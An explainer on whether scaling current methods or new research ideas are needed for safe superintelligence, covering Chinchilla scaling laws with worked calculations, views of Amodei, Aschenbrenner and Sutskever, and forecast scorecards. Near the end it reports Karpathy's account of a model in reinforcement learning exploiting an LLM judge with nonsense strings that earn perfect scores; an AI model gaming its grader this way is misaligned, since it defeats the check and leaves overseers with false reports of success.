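# Whether scaling or new research ideas are needed to reach safe superintelligence

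## What scaling is, and what would count as a new idea

Scaling an AI model means improving it by using more computation, data or parameters with broadly the same method. Since about 2020, this has been the main way companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made their language models more capable. Some researchers expect scaling to keep working until AI systems outperform people at nearly everything. Others think that will first require discovering something basic that current methods lack. A few of them now run what the press calls "neolabs", laboratories that fund long research before they have products. Researchers also disagree about whether making superintelligent systems safe is the same research problem as making them capable.

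Some of the disagreement comes from people on both sides using "scaling" and "new idea" loosely. An equation makes one part of the subject more precise.

### What training measures

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In pre-training, the first stage, developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

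The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one gives a loss of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Raising e to the power of the average loss gives a more intuitive number, the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.

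### The scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as they added parameters, data or compute (the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, which suggested that money was better spent on a bigger model than on a cleverer layout.

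Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the advice on how to spend the money. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that, given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the difference to the earlier team's fixed learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the training steps shrink, which had made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Their formula for the final loss is

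L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6ND operations, since each token requires about two operations per parameter on the way through the network and about four more on the way back to calculate the adjustments.

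The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding had made matters worse. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the DeepMind team itself had used 20 for its own best model. The new fit implies about 20 and removes the contradiction:

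L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### Ten times the compute

That best model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. Suppose a developer has ten times its compute and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The corrected formula gives these values (rounded, so the columns may be off by one in the last digit):

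| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Reducible loss (both penalties) | 0.157 | 0.104 |
| Floor (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

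A tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 34% but the total loss by less than 3%, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could each cite a correct figure that suits them. The model's uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing among 7.2 equally likely options to 6.8, with a floor of about 6.2. Each further tenfold increase removes about another third of the remaining reducible loss, so halving it takes roughly fifty times the compute. Returns keep diminishing along this curve but never reach zero.

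An even split between parameters and tokens is close to the best one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With the corrected exponents, that power is about −0.025, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the ideal ratio by only about 6%.

The example is uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so even the first column lies outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the same formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The floor is uncertain too, with a standard error of 0.03. However, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits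 the same form of law to models that fill in text by removing noise instead of writing from left to right. The exponents are similar, though the best mix uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule would give.

The scaling law is an observed regularity, and nobody has derived it from first principles in a way that guarantees the next data point will fit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, compares it to Moore's law in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. The comparison is right in that both are observed trends. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

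The scaling law is also about predicting text. The floor E limits how well anything can predict a particular body of text, but it isn't a ceiling on intelligence, since predicting the last line of a proof as well as the text allows may take a good deal of mathematics. The average loss can also make a model look more capable than it is. Common, easy tokens make up most of the average, so a model can have an excellent average while failing on the rare tokens that require hard reasoning. The formula doesn't specify how much ability a model gains from a given drop in loss.

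### Three things to scale

Until 2024 "scaling" mostly meant pre-training. It now covers two other kinds of spending, and the equation above describes neither.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training. The model attempts a task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The reward can come from checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on a program. Scaling RL means using more tasks, more attempts per task and longer attempts. Unlike pre-training, RL needs a way to tell good work from bad, which is much easier to build for algebra than for legal strategy.

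Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, with its parameters fixed. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning before its answer, or by producing many answers from which a selection procedure picks one. Each generated token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning from a model of Chinchilla's size takes around 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP. About 420 million such answers would use as much compute as the original training run. There is therefore a lot of room to use more compute on a hard question, but the extra compute is needed again for every question.

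These budgets interact. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that better pre-training makes the later steps easier, because a stronger starting model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error. Expected use also changes how developers pre-train. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on many more tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

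### When an improvement counts as an idea

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length before answering. Developers had already used RL on language models for years, and users had found that asking a model to work step by step improved its answers. But training a model to reason well step by step, by rewarding correct answers, was new enough that people spoke of a new type of model. In its panel report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) still discussed "large reasoning models" under research challenges. By then several laboratories had the method working and were putting more compute into it.

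Supporters of scaling and supporters of new ideas can both claim that result as a victory. Someone who said in early 2024 that bigger pre-training runs would never be enough can point out that the gains came from a change in the training signal. Someone who said that transformers plus compute would be enough can point out that the network was the same kind of network and that the method improved with compute. Both are being honest, but they meant different things by "the same method" and neither wrote down a definition.

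Chinchilla raises a smaller version of the same puzzle. It used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tests. The corrected formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress and measure them by how much less compute is needed for the same result. This gain took research, but hardly anyone would call it a breakthrough in how machines learn.

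A forecast about scaling therefore needs to state what stays fixed. Four claims cover most of the ground, in order of how much new research they require:

1. The same recipe made bigger is enough.
2. The recipe plus ordinary improvements is enough. These include better data, better allocation of compute, more varied RL tasks and other steady algorithmic progress.
3. A breakthrough is needed, but on the same kind of network. The usual candidates are a training method that gives much better generalisation (performing well on cases unlike those seen in training) or continual learning (going on learning after release without losing earlier skills).
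4. A different foundation is needed, for instance one designed around a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation changes, including after an action.

The first claim has few defenders. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours systems of cooperating agents, attributes it to a 2022 DeepMind paper by Reed and colleagues. But Reed and colleagues wrote that scaling data, compute and parameters could yield an agent capable on a large number of tasks, which falls well short of superintelligence. *Position* also treats the diminishing returns in the scaling laws as a bottleneck. Diminishing returns alone don't show this, because a power law has them from the start. The question is whether the next increase in scale is still worth its cost. In practice, even the flagship pre-training runs fit the second claim. Brockman described one of OpenAI's as carrying "maybe two years' worth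 of research".

Sceptics disagree about the third and fourth claims. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer, some blame the way language models learn and others blame the models' structure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now describes 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that has ended, blames the learning, while Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, blames the structure. The article also acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

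Sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill, matters particularly for the third claim. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with fewer tokens than smaller ones, so scale by itself improves sample efficiency. The third claim therefore has to be that scale will not improve it enough.

The line between the last two claims is blurry, and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could fall on either side. *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes him betting that someone will find a new architecture that is as large a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks that preceded them for language. Marcus reads this as a concession that scaling cannot reach the goal, but Altman could expect a better architecture without believing that the present one must fail.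 Transformers and LSTMs are both neural networks that learn by gradually adjusting their parameters, so whether a successor would count as a new foundation depends on whether "foundation" means the architecture or this more basic way of learning.

### Enough for what?

Each claim also needs a stated goal. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to something between the two. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes AGI as a system that can match or exceed humans across the full range of cognitive tasks.

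Ordinary improvements could produce transformative AI even if superintelligence needs a breakthrough. A system could reorganise the economy by doing competent office work cheaply, without having any ideas that its best human colleagues could not have had. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) separates AGI from superintelligence and lists four pathways from one to the other: scaling models and data, shifts of technological paradigm, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement depends on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that improve AI systems. If that works, a breakthrough may still be necessary, but people may not have to make it themselves.

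Safe superintelligence also requires alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in new situations. L(N, D) does not measure this. A model can predict text about honest conduct extremely well, and so have a low loss, whether or not the finished system behaves honestly. A person could therefore accept the second claim for superintelligence and still hold that safe superintelligence needs a discovery nobody has made.

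### What researchers told the AAAI survey

The AAAI panel also surveyed the association's community and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academia and 19% from corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Their answers covered all current AI approaches, not only the language models in the article's headline.

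The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with physical bodies.

The result counts against the first claim but does little to distinguish between the other three, because respondents could have ticked "unlikely" whether they expected steady improvements to suffice or wanted to start again from a new foundation. The answers on reasoning give some support to the fourth claim, as 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic.

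Expert opinion on this subject also changes quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveyed researchers' median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. It adds that answers depend heavily on how the question is framed, and that experts have no track record on AGI that would show how well calibrated they are. AAAI published its report in March 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old, so its respondents had not seen any later models.

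## The case that scaling current methods is enough

Most people who expect scaling to be enough mean scaling current methods with ordinary improvements. They expect this to reach transformative AI and probably go well past it. They argue that loss has fallen predictably as models have grown, and that this has brought abilities nobody built in. Larger models and modest changes in method then overcame several obstacles that researchers had called fundamental. Proponents conclude that a decade of such progress is reason to expect more until there is some sign of it stopping.

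### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the historical part of the case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, massive search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first and then stopped helping, while the cost of computation kept falling.

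This is good evidence about which kinds of method succeed, but weaker evidence that the current method is the last one needed, because most of the successful methods Sutton describes were new as well as using more computation. He also ends by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A network trained on most of the internet contains much of what people have discovered, and Sutton now rejects language models as the way forward.

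### Why predicting text might take understanding

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applied the idea to language models just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design that scales, training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributed a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, that researchers must first find the right algorithms piece by piece and can then scale each one.

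To explain why this should work, he measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that learns how common each letter is gets down to about 5, and one that learns spelling gets to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains look tiny. For example, a model that always gets right whether "Janelle" is "he" or "she" has a lower average loss than one that guesses at random, but the difference is less than 0.02 bits per character.

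Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits and the remaining gap at more than 0.4. He argued that to close that gap, a model would have to learn cause and effect, common sense, and how to keep track of which characters are alive. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums but not all the arithmetic on the internet, so eventually the most efficient way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic.

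### The big blob of compute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has held much the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His view is that clever techniques don't matter very much. He listed seven things that do: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

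Predicting text and reaching a goal through RL are both objectives that scale. Amodei said that RL scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same amount, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that there is no publicly known scaling law for RL. Other companies have published some charts for mathematics contests, but for other tasks outsiders have only Amodei's statement.

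Patel also asked why companies build special training environments to teach models Excel or Slack if models learn anything like people do. Amodei replied that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web and began to generalise. He thinks RL is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, and that the environments are meant to add breadth. He granted that models need far more words than a person ever sees. He called this a puzzle but said it probably doesn't matter, since training also has to provide some of what people got from evolution.

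Amodei gave 90% odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, and roughly even odds that it will arrive in one to three. Anthropic buys compute more cautiously than those odds might suggest because, Fortune (2026) reported, he thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. This caution is consistent with his forecast, since he is less sure how quickly revenue will follow the technology than he is about the technology itself.

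### What ideas are for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, accounts for new ideas more explicitly in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He treats algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. Individual discoveries look random, but he argues that together they arrive at a steady rate, worth about half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). Other developers then adopt each new method, and it soon becomes a standard part of training.

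Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic progress of all kinds may account for most of the recent gains, which is in some tension with Amodei's remark about cleverness. The two views are compatible if no single idea matters much, since another would have been found in its place. Supporters could then count any breakthrough as part of the recipe afterwards, as with o1, but Aschenbrenner at least commits to a rate of algorithmic progress.

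One of Aschenbrenner's main examples of an obstacle that models overcame is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of it, and its creators wrote that simply making models bigger would be impractical and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. The best score reached 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. He counts this as a defeat for scepticism, but he also credits chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps, with the equivalent of more than ten times the compute on such problems. MATH's creators were therefore right that the method had to change, but they overestimated how hard it would be to find the change.

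### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's forecast adds up the multipliers. Compute and algorithmic efficiency together make "effective compute", which he counts for the four years up to GPT-4 and projects for the four years after it:

| Growth in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
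| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

His best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) is higher than his own trend lines give. Half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms add up to 4 over four years. The fifth depends on a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he called plausible. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 4 OOMs would leave about a fifth of the reducible loss and 5 would leave about an eighth, though both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data used to fit the formula.

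Further progress comes from "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as chain-of-thought prompting, access to tools, and RL from human feedback. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, found that GPT-4's base model completed 5% of a set of agent tasks. The version OpenAI first released completed 20%, and later improvements in training, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner expected the largest remaining gain to come from longer reasoning. Models in 2024 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of thought, which he equated to a few minutes of human work, and he suggested that "a small amount of RL" might teach them to use far more. Three months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which was trained with RL to reason for longer, much as he had suggested.

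He also acknowledged that this path could fail. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, contained only about 30 trillion after basic removal of duplicates. He wrote that progress would plateau without something new. He expected laboratories to find a way around the data shortage, but he called it a key research problem, so even this most confident version of the scaling case depends on research succeeding.

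*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades the growth in effective compute as on track, based on a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle. The audit found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models scattered by about a factor of three on either side of the trend. The scorecard leaves open the central claim, that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Its author discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped substantially with the research and drafting.

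In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave its best guess that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it was very unsure of this (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). If the guess is right, bigger single runs contributed little to the following year's progress.

According to the scorecard, one of Aschenbrenner's predictions was plainly wrong. He expected secret algorithms to give the leading American companies a lasting advantage over open-source developers, but by its estimate the best open models are only three to six months behind. One reader replied that the gap is much wider. If the scorecard is right, new ideas become part of the field's common methods even faster than Aschenbrenner's theory requires.

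### From lower loss to general ability

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from falling loss to general ability. Branwen admitted that he didn't know what a model with a loss 30% below GPT-3's could do and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either. He also worried that reasoning might need more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to think.

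His comparison with people is shaky too. He cites a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who used people's guesses to put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A gap of 0.4 above 0.7 puts the models of 2020 at about 1.1, so if the upper end of Shannon's range is right, they already predicted text better than people did, though they plainly didn't reason better. Either the true figure is near the lower end of Shannon's range, or average loss is a poor guide to reasoning.

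Aschenbrenner argues by analogy, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He concedes that the comparison is flawed. A teenager who passes an exam can usually do many things that the exam doesn't test, and a model may not be able to. Patel had encountered this problem. In 2023 Amodei told him that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of office work.

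Sceptics have also made bad predictions at this step. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* forecast that GPT-3's successors would get better at text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". By February 2026, Amodei was saying that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. A sceptic might fairly reply that RL was responsible for much of this progress, not text prediction alone.

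That answer also shows how the scaling case can now avoid its weak step, the assumption that an ability will appear as the loss falls. Where developers can check the result, they can train for the ability directly. It is less certain that scaling will work for tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Amodei calls this his one remaining technical uncertainty. He told Patel that skills already carry over substantially from checkable tasks to these, but he gave no measurements. If they carry over only in part, scaling could still automate a great deal of software and mathematics without producing superintelligence.

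### How the forecasts have done

The people making this case have a financial interest in it. Amodei's company sells AI models, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay. Their forecasts are therefore worth checking against events, as the AI Futures Project has done with its own in unusual detail.

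*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI systems fully automating coding in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so it is reasonable to grade the scenario as a forecast.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The group had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at around $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The group had also overestimated how much AI was speeding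 up AI research. It told a reader that it had made that estimate before METR published a trial in which software developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools.

The AI Futures Project's second-quarter update for 2026 raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because the project dropped older predictions from the calculation, including its poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores. It also graded research speed-up by comparing one of its own estimates with another.

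The AI Futures Project's expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the group had expected. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

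In a simple model from the second-quarter update, the time until an automated coder arrives depends heavily on how much AI speeds up coding now, which is uncertain. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles coding speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If the current speed-up is instead 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching twentyfold takes about 44 months.

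Forecasts based on compute have also been too slow. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She came close on spending and on the price of computation. Her largest error was underestimating how quickly researchers would find better methods. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. Over four years, the first rate produces a threefold gain and the second an 81-fold gain.

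## The case that a better way of learning is missing

The best-known version of this case comes from Ilya Sutskever. He worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that turned most AI researchers towards neural networks, and later on GPT-3. He now runs Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which does research and has no product. Sutskever still believes in neural networks and large computers, but he thinks current models learn badly and that nobody has published a way to make them learn as people do.

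### Only one internet

In December 2024 Sutskever gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which was honouring a paper he had written ten years earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It was one of two papers chosen for their lasting influence (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). He showed a slide from 2014 with the conclusion that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was sure to succeed. He then predicted the end of pre-training "as we know it", because compute keeps growing but data doesn't. "We have but one internet", he said (transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*). He called data the fossil fuel of AI. The Decoder noted that files, unlike oil, can be copied, so he probably meant that the knowledge in them is finite.

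In the corrected Chinchilla formula, once the number of training tokens stops growing, the loss caused by limited data stays constant however large the network becomes. At 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Common Crawl, that loss is 0.025, a third of the corresponding figure for Chinchilla. A network of about 2.2 trillion parameters, trained with some 4 × 10^26 FLOP, would bring the loss caused by limited size down to the same level. In any larger network, more than half of the reducible loss would come from limited data, which adding parameters would not reduce. This estimate assumes that all text is equally useful and that developers use it only once, and it extrapolates far beyond the fitted data. The formula also predicts that returns fade gradually, which is milder than the word "end" suggests.

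Sutskever listed agents, synthetic data and inference compute as things people were trying next, and approved of all of them without saying which would work. When an audience member asked whether language models can generalise beyond their training data, he said that they do to some degree, but people do it much better. He also said that standards for generalisation had risen enormously. It once meant handling a phrase that wasn't word for word in the dataset, but now, when a model does well in a mathematics contest, people suspect that it memorised a forum discussion.

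### Back to research, with bigger computers

Eleven months later, that last remark had become Sutskever's main argument. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and that research was now the bottleneck again. Companies had loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment. Spending more on data and compute reliably produced a better model, while paying researchers to look for new ideas might produce nothing.

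He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a real difference but not to transform everything. The scaling law can't settle whether he is right, because it predicts loss rather than ability.

Companies have also started to put more compute into reinforcement learning, and Sutskever gathered from posts on Twitter that they were using more for it than for pre-training. He wouldn't call this scaling. Each attempt is long and teaches the model little, so he would ask whether the same computers could be used more productively.

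Finding a better way of learning may not take the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two GPUs (the chips used for training), and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Researchers can therefore find an idea with little compute but need much more to distinguish it from the many that stop working at larger scales.

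### The two students

Sutskever cites the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness as evidence that something is wrong. For example, a model that passes very hard evaluations can introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

He suggested that RL might make models too single-minded, but he focused more on how companies choose what to train on. In pre-training, they used everything. For RL, someone has to design each environment, a set of tasks with a way to score them, and he had heard that every company has teams producing them. He suspected that these teams, perhaps without meaning to, take inspiration from the benchmarks on which they want the next release to look good, which Patel jokingly described as the researchers gaming the reward.

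Sutskever compared this to two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, working through every problem and memorising every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Current models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate variations on them.

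Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. He named the missing property but didn't explain it. The part about benchmarks is also hearsay, though Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge making a related point. Millidge attributes part of the improvement on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and worked answers for the abilities being tested. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, which programmers built by writing down specialists' rules.

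If that is how models improve, developers can keep adding environments, which is how Amodei hopes to get broad ability, or they can look for a method by which practice in one environment improves performance in others. Sutskever thinks finding such a method is the real problem. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Is it just evolution?

Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do, on top of any inherited knowledge. A common objection is that people only seem to learn from little data, because evolution gave them much of their knowledge in advance. He accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because a five-year-old's eyesight is already good enough for driving. But people also learn mathematics and programming more efficiently than models do, and our ancestors had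 no use for either.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities or following a sequence of actions. Sutskever also acknowledges that matching human learning might be harder than he hopes if neurons do more computation than researchers think. He says he has opinions about the principle involved but that circumstances prevent him from discussing it, so outsiders can assess his account of the problem but not his ideas for solving it.

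### Feedback before the task is over

He did discuss one ingredient, the value function, which in RL is an estimate of how much reward a learner can still expect from its present position. If the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing doesn't have to wait for checkmate to know that something went wrong.

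As Sutskever understands it, developers train reasoning models without this. The model works on a problem for perhaps thousands of steps, a grader scores the result, and training applies that one score to every step. Suppose that a model is fixing a program and that half its attempts succeed. One successful attempt might go like this:

| What the model does | Estimated chance of success afterwards | Feedback with a value function | Feedback from the final score only |
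|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the task | 0.50 | – | – |
| Finds the faulty function | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Begins rewriting an unrelated file | 0.20 | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| Undoes the rewrite | 0.55 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Repairs the function; the tests pass | 1.00 | +0.45 | +0.50 |

With a value function, the feedback on each step is the change in the estimated chance of success. The four changes add up to +0.50, which is the final score of 1 minus the 0.50 expected at the start. The other method gives that +0.50 to every step, so it makes the pointless rewrite more likely. The value function penalises the rewrite as soon as it happens, whether or not the model finishes the task.

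Given enough attempts, the simpler method also learns to avoid such rewrites, because attempts containing them fail more often. Sutskever likewise said that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly. He sees value functions as a gain in efficiency and poor generalisation as the deeper problem.

These estimates are hard to get. Patel mentioned a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model R1, which suggested that it may be hard to predict success from a half-finished chain of reasoning. Sutskever called this a lack of faith in deep learning. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, had given a more specific warning the month before in *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel. He said that laboratories often use a second language model to judge partial work, and that the model in training learns to produce work that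 the judge wrongly scores highly. In one case, the rewards suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was unlike anything in the judge's training data and happened to get full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but it would still give high scores to endless other nonsense strings.

A value function is learned, so it is only as reliable as its ability to generalise to new situations. People's sense of how they are doing seems to be much more reliable. Sutskever thinks emotions may be part of the reason. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution may have built in some simple emotions that shape people's value function and work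 well in a wide range of circumstances, though not in all of them. Hunger, for example, can mislead people where food is plentiful.

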